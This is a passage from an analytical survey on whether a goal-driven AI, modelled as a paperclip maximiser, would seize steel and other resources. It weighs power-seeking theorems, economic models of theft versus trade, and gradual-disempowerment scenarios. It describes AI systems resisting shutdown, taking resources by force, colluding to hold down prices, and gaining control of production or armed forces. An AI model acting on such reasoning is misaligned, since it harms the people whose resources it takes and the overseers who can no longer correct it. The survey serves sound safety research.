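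In the model, rivals and people who fight back are only part of the environment, and the system can predict what they will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list competition between similarly powerful agents as a problem for future work. They accept that the agent would trade with people whenever trade brought in more than force, but think trade would no longer do so once the agent was much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

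Finally, the theorems consider only actions the agent can already take. If diverting the cargo isn't one of them, the theorems give no reason to expect it. They describe what a system would do with control over the hospital's steel, but don't address how it would get that control.

### A million paperclips and no more

Limiting the number of paperclips looks like an obvious precaution. A million paperclips need only half a tonne of steel, so a system whose goal was to make exactly that many would seem to have no use for a hospital's girders.

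In the model, this mostly works. If the system can make a million clips from its own wire, more steel can't raise its score. No plan *b* has a score above *u*, so Theorems 2 and 3 do not apply. Theorem 1 still applies, so some best plan may take steel for no benefit, but it ties with plans that take nothing.

The argument that limits fail therefore depends on uncertainty, which the model leaves out. Bostrom's system with 32 paperclips kept checking them because it could never be completely sure of the count. If a system scores 1 for reaching its target and 0 for missing it, its expected score is the probability that it has succeeded. It can keep raising that probability with recounts, spare clips and guards.

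Some rough numbers suggest how much the argument proves. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the batch is short, and each independent recount has a 1% chance of missing a shortage. After three clean recounts, the chance that the batch is short is about

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million

No further precaution against a short batch can add more than that to the system's expected score. Suppose diverting the hospital's steel carries a one-in-a-million risk that somebody traces the theft and melts down the clips. The system would then expect to lose a hundred times as much as it could gain, so it would leave the steel alone.

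A system with no limit, however, would take the cargo at the same risk to gain the extra 40 billion clips, unless it had more than 40 quadrillion to lose. Making that many would take over ten years of the world's steel. A maximiser that expected to fill the galaxy with paperclips would have that much to lose, and might wait for a safer opportunity. The system with a million clips would have almost nothing to gain from one.

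A limit therefore protects people as long as taking things is risky, but it protects them much less if the system can take things safely and without giving anything up, which is the case Bostrom had in mind.

The wording of the target also matters. A system told to make a million clips by Friday would have little reason to act after that. If it were told to keep a million clips in existence, it could lose them to rust, fire or people who recycle old paperclips, and over centuries those risks are far greater than one in 100 million. The system would then have a reason to build stores, post guards and treat people as one of the dangers.

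Another option is a system that accepts any plan that is good enough, an idea that the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because building a powerful maximiser to do the job would also count as good enough. Bending half a tonne of wire would meet the same threshold, so which plan the system chose would depend on how it searched for plans.

### When nobody knows the goal

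If training produced a system's goal, its owners might not know what that goal was. It would then help to know how many possible goals lead a system to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result about this.

They use a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is the way of acting that collects the most reward. Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state *s* by how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

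POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent at a dead end has a power of ½, because it gets whatever reward is there. An agent that can choose between two places to stay has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With nine places, its power is 9/10. In this sense, a coil of wire rod that could become nails, springs or paperclips gives its owner more power than a box of finished clips.

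The main theorem is based on counting goals, where each way of assigning rewards to outcomes is a different goal. Imagine a system that will end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, making clips or making nails. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and "switched off" gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, the system gets a higher reward by staying on. If it had 1,000 ways to stay on, being off would be best in one of every 1,001 assignments.

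Turner and colleagues prove a more general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, and the sets meet some technical conditions on how they overlap, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, in which dying leads to a single "game over" screen and surviving leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

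This is much stronger support for the claim that a system with an unknown goal would resist a shutdown than for the claim that it would take the world's steel. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

The wish to keep options open can even protect things. In another of their examples, a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase can't be unbroken. A system with the same wish would have a reason not to cut up girders until it knew what it needed. It might still hoard them, which wouldn't help the hospital.

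Counting rearrangements also doesn't establish how likely a goal is. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and a system may not end up pursuing the reward it was trained on. Real systems also aren't optimal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on why a capable system might try to weaken human oversight, describes two later results that partly address these objections. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's result covers many decision rules besides perfect optimisation. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider goals that fit a system's training, and conclude that an agent that learned one of them would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both results are mathematical and don't measure how often real training produces such agents.

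### How far the philosophers' criticisms reach

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what to expect from an agent with randomly chosen desires. Clark reports that Gallow found biases towards certain choices, but no guarantees. The agent would be somewhat more likely to preserve its desires and to make choices that leave it more options later. Gallow didn't find a similar bias towards survival, and thought the odds that the agent would promote its own survival were no better than even. He also argued that the size of any bias depends on how the desires are chosen.

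Clark replies that some conclusions don't depend on assuming random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever the agent's other desires. Similarly, a system with the goal of making paperclips has a reason to acquire steel, since paperclips are made of it. Gallow's doubts are a stronger challenge to the claim that most goals lead to taking steel. A system that wanted to prove theorems would have some use for metal, for instance in computers, but perhaps not enough to make stealing it worthwhile. Clark concedes that predicting behaviour requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

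Gallow's second objection, which Tarsney quotes, is that if "power" just means being able to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful and the thesis is true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also imply something about what an agent would give up. It will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better for every possible goal.

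Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges when used to support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. That claim requires agents that disempower humanity, and showing that more options are useful falls far short of showing that. The remark by Turner and colleagues about what they do not yet understand supports him. In defence of the thesis, Tarsney points out that both philosophers' arguments are mainly negative. They find the case for power-seeking incomplete, but they don't show that capable systems won't seek power.

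Tarsney then tries to make a better case. He models an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that end in outcomes. The agent knows what it wants, but an observer doesn't, so the observer treats every way of swapping values between outcomes as equally likely. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. If one branch offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly assigned values is more likely to choose it. If that branch widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money and energy might widen the range in this way, though he admits that treating them like this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

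His negative result limits how often this helps. Many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without some knowledge of the agent's goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, with each of the rest at 1 in 12. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with A, which rules that outcome out, while an agent that wants only one outcome does better with B, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Real choices often involve trade-offs like this. A system might have to choose between a large stock of steel and a good relationship with its suppliers, and nobody could predict its choice just from knowing that both are useful.

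Someone can have power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing by it. His example is a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but are so obliging that any of them could get a different pizza just by asking, so each has complete power over the order. Steel is different because a tonne made into paperclips can't also hold up a hospital, so a system that gains control of it takes that control from someone else.

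He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction. The important exception is an agent with a good chance of becoming able to bring about nearly any outcome it likes. For such an agent, the trade-offs mostly disappear, and almost any goal is a reason to take that chance, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying. Among many agents of similar strength, pursuing power is risky and closes off other options, and the thesis is much less useful for predicting what any of them will do.

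A system that runs one clip factory and depends on other people's mills may have good reasons to honour its contracts, since a theft could end its supply of wire. Tarsney thinks the most interesting thing to calculate would be how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and would lose a lot by failing. That would require well-founded estimates of what goals such systems end up with and how much they would lose.

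## The view that trade or restraint would serve the system better

Economists tend to treat theft as one way of getting something among several, and ask which is cheapest. By that test, a system that wanted only paperclips would take steel only if

expected haul − cost of conflict − lost production > what it could buy

Suppose a mill holds 100,000 tonnes of wire rod. The system has enough money either to buy 20,000 tonnes or to pay for an attempt to seize the whole stock. A fight would damage some of the system's own wire and machines. The mill would also stop supplying it afterwards, a loss equivalent to 10,000 tonnes a year after subtracting what the system would have paid. A system that looked four years ahead would count that loss as 40,000 tonnes. These figures are invented, but they show how the answer changes with the system's power.

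| The system's position | Expected haul (tonnes) | Cost of conflict | Lost production | Net gain from taking | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with a 30% chance of success | 30,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | −30,000 | Buy |
| Strong, with a 90% chance | 90,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | Take |
| Certain to win without a fight | 100,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 60,000 | Take |
| Certain to win, and looks ten years ahead | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | Buy |
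| Certain to win, and can run the mill without people | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | Take |

A more powerful system is more likely to win a fight and would lose less in one. But if it still needs the mill's workers to make steel, and its goals extend over enough future years, the prospect of losing future steel can restrain it even when nobody can fight it.

Punishment makes conflict less worthwhile for the system only if people would carry it out. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts with a game in which a paperclip system needs zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft, for example by cutting off its electricity or computing power. If they would lose more by punishing the theft than they lost from it, they let it go, and a system that foresees this will steal. One missing steel coil may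 not be worth a court case, so a system that took single coils from a thousand builders might escape the punishment that would deter it from taking a whole cargo.

### When power has a price

The table treats the system's power as given. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2018) asked how much power a paperclip system would choose to acquire if power itself used up resources. He borrowed a model from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, called the jungle, in which force replaces buying and selling. Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Using force consumes no resources, and the weak can't band together.

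In Gans's version, people's strengths run from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount of resources held by people of strength *s*. The paperclip system starts with no resources and a strength of 0. It can raise its strength to *y* by spending c(y), and each further step costs at least as much as the last. The amount it has left for paperclips is

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral adds up everything that people weaker than *y* hold. The system gains by getting stronger as long as the next people it could rob hold more than the extra strength costs. If this is true at every strength, so that f(s) > c′(s), where c′(s) is the cost of the next small increase in strength, the system becomes stronger than everyone and takes everything. Gans also gives a second set of conditions, which is a special case of this one.

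Suppose people hold 100 million tonnes of steel between them, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1, and the system must use c(y) tonnes to reach strength y. If c(y) is 40y² million, reaching full strength uses 40 million tonnes and brings in 100 million, leaving the system with 60 million. If c(y) is 100y² million, reaching full strength uses up all the steel it brings in. The system then does best by stopping at a strength of 0.5, where it takes 50 million tonnes from the weaker half of people and uses 25 million to do so. The stronger half keep their steel because taking it would use more steel than it brought in.

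The system can also use only the resources it has already taken for each step, so the first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain this first step by the system's ability to persuade people or trade services with them. Taking everything also requires research, because today's technology can't use timber or farmland to make paperclips. In the model, the system spends resources on widening the range of materials it can use, until the last unit it spends makes only one more unit usable.

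Gans's jungle model accounts for what it takes to acquire power, but robbing people in it never reduces what they produce the following year. That lost production was the main thing that held back the strongest buyer in the table.

### Why the system might not build a stronger one

Gans's argument for restraint depends on the assumption that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, the paperclip system would therefore have to switch on an AI whose goal is gaining power.

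A paperclip system that switched on a power-seeking AI would be in the same position as people who switch on a paperclip system. Gans says a control problem arises when the new system wants something different from its creator, wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker hold, and is stronger than its creator. The power-seeking AI would meet all three conditions. It would take the paperclip system's wire and use it to gain more power, leaving no paperclips, so the paperclip system would do better to leave it switched off. The paperclip system could still build AIs to do research, because it could withhold resources from an AI that had no power. Those AIs would refuse to build a power-seeker because they would face the same control problem.

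He concludes that such a system would get all its resources through voluntary trade, and that people could not be worse off because of it. The second conclusion doesn't follow for people outside the trade. If the system's buying drove up the price of steel, a town might have to give up its water tower even though it took no part in those purchases.

The paperclip system might try to avoid the problem by giving the new AI the goal of fetching steel for it. Gans replies, with a version of Bostrom's counting problem, that the new AI could never be sure that it had enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it would go on using resources that its creator wanted for paperclips. This makes some waste likely, but it doesn't establish that the creator would end up with nothing. A system that values only paperclips could also try copying its own goal into its successor, an option people lack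 because they struggle to write down everything they value.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives Gans some support. An agent designing its successor decides exactly what that successor looks like, but it still has to judge whether something more intelligent than itself is trustworthy, and it may not fully understand its own goals. A system whose goal came out of training could easily lack that understanding.

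Gans leaves open whether a system that rewrites itself, instead of building a separate AI, could commit itself to its original goal. If it could, the argument for restraint would fail, and the system would again take everything whenever power was easy enough to gain. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Tegmark finds it plausible, as Bostrom did, that an AI would try to keep its goals as it became more capable. It might not succeed, however. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses agents that can alter themselves and finds that imperfect optimisation can make their goals drift exponentially, while incomplete knowledge does not. A system that understood this risk would have a reason to be as cautious as Gans expects, but one that didn't might rewrite itself and end up with little interest in paperclips.

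Rivals would further weaken the case for restraint. Gans's paperclip system has no competitors, but if it had some, leaving its own power-seeking AI switched off might only let a competitor's take the wire. AI companies have started to pursue AI that designs better AI, although the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcome. He reports that some people compare the companies' position to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody went ahead, but each does better individually by going ahead. Others at an event he attended thought the comparison inaccurate.

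Conitzer also asked a commercial AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and the AI did both without detailed instructions. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, so the exercise doesn't test whether an AI would refuse to build something it couldn't control.

### A ruler that takes only part

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes a much more powerful system. His superintelligence is strong enough to control any AI it builds, no government can punish it, and it puts no value on human welfare. It may still hold back for the sake of the steel, or in his example the zinc, that people have yet to make.

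He first imagines several equally strong superintelligences, each able to rob the people in its own area but not its rivals. People can move some of their production between areas. If the local superintelligence takes everything, some of them leave for good, so it may do better to take only as much as they will tolerate.

Thompson then considers people under a single ruler, who can't leave. They still have little reason to make things that the ruler will take, so output falls after a complete seizure. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold over a country has an interest in its prosperity.

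The same calculation covers both cases. Let *S* be what the ruler gets in the first year by taking everything, and *s* what it gets in each later year. If it takes only part, it gets *T* every year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values steel next year compared with steel now. Taking part is at least as good if

T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

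Suppose a town makes 100,000 tonnes of steel a year. The ruler can take all of it once and 20,000 tonnes a year after that, or take 50,000 tonnes every year. Taking half is worth at least as much as taking everything when the discount factor δ is at least 50,000 ÷ 80,000, or 0.625. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking half each year is worth 500,000 tonnes to the ruler today, and taking everything is worth 280,000. At 0.5, taking half is worth 100,000 tonnes and taking everything is worth 120,000, so a ruler this impatient takes everything.

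Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. The maximiser that Yudkowsky defined would also be patient, because its score counts a paperclip made next century the same as one made today. A deadline would make it less patient. Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the short term, hoping they would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire with a system that was already powerful, because it would have no reason to leave anything for next year. The order to make a million paperclips by Friday, which looked fairly safe in the last section, would be dangerous if the system could already take whatever it needed before the deadline.

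In Thompson's bleakest case, the system has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by making only as much zinc as they need, which leaves no surplus to steal. If the system wants more, it has to pay in advance, and it will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If trading is worth 10 to it and ignoring people is worth 8, it has to value the later delivery at 80% or more of an immediate one. This works only if people hold back production together and the system cannot force them to work. Thompson's game ensures both by treating humanity as a single player and letting the system only steal, trade or ignore people.

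The ruler is still not kind, since it can take half the town's steel for ever and give nothing in return. Thompson extends the argument to slavery and concludes that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract. By the same reasoning, the owner would feed a retired steelworker only if neglecting him made those still working do less.

His claim is that complete confiscation requires three failures at once: people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and it is impatient.

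### Whether people would be worth keeping

The case of trapped people also requires that they be worth more to the ruler than the land, energy and metal they use. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. A superintelligence might make zinc faster than people, but it would leave the zinc to them if its computing power were better used to design tiny machines.

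Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) accepts the principle of comparative advantage but disputes that it shows a superintelligence would do better to trade with humans. He imagines two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. If each does more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need 25 and 45. But in this example both countries' workers go on existing whatever happens, and the calculation leaves out what somebody else could do with their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay.

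The energy figures from the steel example show how demanding the condition could become. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 8.6 million joules a day, which is enough to make the steel for about 860 paperclips. Growing food takes far more energy than the body uses. If one person's food needs 1,000 square metres of cropland, the sunlight on that land could make half a tonne of steel a day, or about 180 tonnes a year, if no energy were wasted. A system that captured only a fifth of the sunlight could still make 36 tonnes a year. The world now uses 209 kilograms of steel per person per year, so a system that took all of it would get far less than it could by using the farmland.

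This comparison matters only once the system is short of land or energy. Until then it can put its solar panels in a desert, so it loses little by leaving farmland to feed steelworkers. To replace the steelworkers, the system also needs machines that can do their jobs, not just the energy from their land.

Wages raise the same issue. Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that comparative advantage guarantees people some gain from trade but not enough to live on. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human work, and models output as

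Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add to 1. If AGI can do all human work, running more of it is like adding workers. Investment can add machines, but nobody can add land. Suppose land's exponent is 0.2. Multiplying labour and capital by ten would then multiply output by only about 6.3, and wages would fall by 37% unless technology improved.

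Barnett thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years but will eventually run into physical limits. The lowest possible wage would then depend on the energy needed to run an AI, which could be less than a person needs to survive. He guessed that there was a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds that as computing power expands, wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to replace the worker.

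Even if wages were low, Barnett points out, people could live on dividends or government support. But someone has to respect their property or pay the support, and Thompson's ruler does either only if it benefits. Thompson also considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that has no use for anything people own. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to reduce its pollution. But a paperclip maximiser could still want people's iron and sunlight long after it stopped needing their labour. To pay it, people would have to offer something it couldn't get more easily without them.

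His model therefore fits best while a system is strong enough to take steel but still needs people to make it. The system's patience protects people during that period, but it also gives the system a reason to invest in machines that would replace them, since it would benefit from those machines for a very long time.

### Making agents pay for the harm they cause

Another proposal changes the price of taking. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, would charge each AI agent for the harm that its choices cause others. Every agent reports how much it values each possible outcome. A central mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value, and each agent pays the difference between what the others could have had without it and what they get:

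payment = others' best total without the agent − others' total under the chosen outcome

Suppose a hospital's builders value a cargo of steel at $14 million and a paperclip system values it at $11 million. The builders get the cargo and pay $11 million, the value the system would have got from it. If the system valued it at $16 million, it would get the steel and pay $14 million. In this simple version, neither side can gain by lying about its valuation, because the figure it reports affects whether it gets the cargo but not the price it would pay.

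Ng and colleagues apply this to the paperclip maximiser. They expect the rewards for making more paperclips to shrink while the harm to everyone else grows, until the mechanism picks an outcome in which production stops. But the rewards wouldn't shrink for a maximiser that values the billionth clip as much as the first. It would bid whatever it could afford, so the charge would stop it only when its money ran out.

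In a simulation of a related scheme, two learning agents, each representing an oil refinery, bid for pollution permits. When each agent was rewarded for its own profit, the average price settled at about $100 a permit. When the agents were rewarded for their joint profit, they learned to keep the price at zero without communicating. A paperclip system that controlled several apparently separate buyers might hold down the price of steel in the same way.

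Somebody also has to run the mechanism and collect the money. The operator of a steel exchange or freight-booking platform could make payment a condition of using it, and a government could require every large buyer to trade there. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fundamental way to enforce the charges outside platforms built for the purpose, and that the scheme would not work on agents "in the wild". The scheme also requires agents of roughly equal power, so it could not force a single dominant superintelligence to stop making paperclips.

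### How much of what people value would survive

Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, suspects in *Let's make paperclips!* that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". He points out that it would need vast amounts of steel, which would require better mining, new sources of energy and missions to other planets. Machines capable of all this would do a great deal of science. They might also need play and art to keep thinking creatively, and if their software varied, they might form partnerships or something like friendships. He compares this with evolution, which selected for little besides reproduction and still produced music.

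In his account, what happens next depends on whether anything enforces the goal. Without a central controller, machines that devoted more resources to copying themselves and fewer to making paperclips would spread, and paperclip-making might survive only as a useless habit. With a central controller, the machines might cooperate like cells in a body, although some would stop cooperating, as cancer cells do.

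*You can't get more paperclips that way*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, argues against this view. It warns against finding a pleasant plan that makes some paperclips and assuming that the system would choose it. There will generally be a less pleasant plan that makes more, and a maximiser will keep looking until it finds that plan. The article suggests imagining the system as a machine that simply outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips, so that there is no mind to persuade. It also compares the assumption to that of biologists before the 1960s who expected natural selection to make animals limit their own breeding for the good of their environment.

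This weakens Arun's case for art more than his case for science. A maximiser needs metallurgy to make better use of ore, but it would keep an orchestra only if music led to more paperclips than the same metal and energy could produce in any other way. Evolution could leave music in place because it wasn't a search for the plan with the most offspring. Arun's machines might keep art if no controller enforced the goal, but they would then no longer act as a paperclip maximiser. He also accepts that a system indifferent to human life would be catastrophic for people, who might not exist in the world he describes.

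Arbital applies the same argument to trade. People could make paperclips for the system under comparative advantage, but the system could get more by taking them apart for their atoms and building better paperclip-makers. This assumes the system can already take people apart and build their replacements. If it still depends on a mill that people run, it may lose more wire than it gains by attacking them, and buying from them could produce the most paperclips.

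## The view that people would hand over control of production themselves

People could lose control of steel without anyone seizing it if enough companies adopt delegated control, meaning they knowingly give a system authority over purchasing, production or transport. A steelmaker might put a system in charge of its mill because the system schedules furnaces better than the managers do, and a mine and a shipping line might do the same. The argument over taking and trading mostly assumes instead that people run the mill and that a system has to get the metal from them.

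### How control could slip away

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of this kind as more realistic than a surprise takeover. He argued that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try many strategies and keep whichever ones raise the score. People therefore give systems measurable substitutes for what they want, such as profit in place of useful products. As the systems improve, they find ways to raise these measures without bringing people any closer to what they wanted.

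Suppose a steelmaker judges its sales system by the share of orders that arrive on time. The system could raise that share by turning away difficult orders, such as a town's order of steel for a water tower, because rejected orders wouldn't count as late.

Christiano expects people to notice such problems and fix the measures, and he expects this to work for a while. He thinks the arrangement would eventually become too complicated for people to correct, so they would use more machine learning to correct it, which would also optimize for something easy to measure. He doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

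The second half of Christiano's post describes a harsher failure. It argues that training keeps whatever performs well, and that a system that sought influence for its own sake would perform well, because good work is a way to gain influence. Such systems would cooperate until people depended on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together, perhaps during a war. After that, the systems would have little reason to cooperate. In the comments on LessWrong, Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording had led readers to miss the end state, in which AI systems control the armed forces. Christiano agreed that he had been misunderstood and said military control was a central example of what he meant by influence. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

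Andrew Critch (2021) put more of the blame on competition between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies buy software that manages their staff and recommends decisions. Those that automate most can negotiate and deliver fastest, so the others copy them or fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading with one another, until together they can supply everything they need. Critch calls this a "production web". People receive many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing any harm. In the end, the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

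Critch tells the story several times with different details to make the point that the ending stays the same. In one version software replaces the managers first, and in another it replaces the engineers first. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting or shutting down a single company might make as little difference.

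Critch's story doesn't fully explain why the companies stop serving their owners. Shareholders need oxygen, so a system that faithfully ran a company for them would presumably protect their supply. Boards struggling to keep up with faster rivals might review fewer and fewer decisions, letting small departures from what they wanted add up. Critch also describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of training, but that is again Christiano's problem of systems with the wrong goals.

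Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its operator asked. In their account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. If AI does the work, companies and governments can ignore people more easily, and votes and strikes lose much of their force.

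In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

These accounts call for different remedies. Better methods for making AI systems do what people intend would prevent most of what Christiano fears. Critch would also want companies and countries to agree to compete less fiercely. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough, because even a perfectly obedient AI workforce would end a government's dependence on its citizens' taxes. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

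### The steel example without a seizure

Suppose separate AI systems run an iron mine, a steel mill, a shipping line and a factory, each for a different company. The paperclip market is too small to keep the factory busy, so the factory makes diggers, rolling equipment and ships' engines instead and sells them to the other three companies.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a simpler version in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on Slate Star Codex. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses the robots to produce steel. The two could keep trading and growing "without caring whether anybody else wanted either".

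At first, the four companies sell mostly to people. Then the mill's system gives the factory priority because it pays slightly more than builders do and orders the same grade every week. The shipping line offers the mill a discount for steady cargo. The mine spends its profits on more diggers because nothing else earns as much. Nobody breaks a contract, but each year the town asks for a quote for its water tower and the price is higher.

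A hypothetical example shows how slowly the harm could appear. Suppose companies like these start by buying 2% of the world's finished steel, and their purchases grow by 20% a year while world output grows by 3%.

| Year | World steel (million tonnes) | Used by the automated companies | Left for everyone else | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,718 | 34 | 1,684 | 2% |
| 10 | 2,309 | 213 | 2,096 | 9% |
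| 15 | 2,677 | 529 | 2,147 | 20% |
| 20 | 3,103 | 1,317 | 1,786 | 42% |
| 25 | 3,597 | 3,278 | 319 | 91% |

The amount left for everyone else rises for about fourteen years. In year 20 it is still higher than at the start, although the companies' share has grown from 2% to 42%. By year 25, most of the amount left for everyone else is gone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar "hollow economy", in which measured activity booms while human control disappears and AI activity crowds out real consumption.

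The weakest assumption is that world output grows by only 3% a year. Companies with that much machinery would probably build new mines and mills. If they built enough to cover their own growth, other buyers would keep their steel, and the competition would move to ore, energy and land.

### Why no company can easily withdraw

The mill's owners might foresee the result and tell their system to reserve steel for builders. But their profits would then fall, and a rival mill would take the factory's orders and use the money to expand. Governments face a similar problem in one of Critch's versions of the scenario. Countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance.

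Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out a related trap mathematically. Each of *N* identical firms chooses what fraction α of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the firm *s*, but each further job is harder to automate, at an extra cost of *k*α. Laid-off workers also spend less, which costs the whole industry ℓ in sales for every job lost. Because the firms share that loss equally, the firm that automated the job bears only ℓ ÷ N of it. It therefore automates up to

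α = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

whereas the firms would all make more money if they stopped at

α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

With ten firms, *s* at $70, ℓ at $35 and *k* at $100, each firm automates 66.5% of its jobs, although 35% would be best for them as a group. The extra automation cuts their gain from about $6.10 per original job to about $1.20. Each firm does better by automating more whatever the others do, so a promise to automate less would not last. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation, $31.50 per automated job in this example, would solve the problem. They find that a universal basic income would not, because it leaves each firm's incentive to automate unchanged.

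Firms that need human customers suffer when people stop buying. The steel companies increasingly sell to one another, so they would lose less and have even less reason to hold back.

Withdrawing also gets harder as people lose the ability to do the work. After ten years of automated scheduling, a steelworks might have nobody left who could plan a day's casting. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to fire them.

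However, people can depend on an AI system without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "disempowerment" only for cases in which people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A steelworks that kept a trained crew and ran without its AI system for one week a year would depend on the system but could still stop using it.

### An experiment with shared resources

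The case above rests on argument and arithmetic. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested one part of it, whether AI agents that each serve a different person share a limited resource badly. They ran up to five recent models through 77 scenarios in four settings, and in each scenario compared a single agent serving everybody with a team that had one agent per user.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their fixes merged into a shared program before a deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant rescheduling another patient. The table gives results for two models when team members could message each other.

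| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software fixes | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software fixes | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

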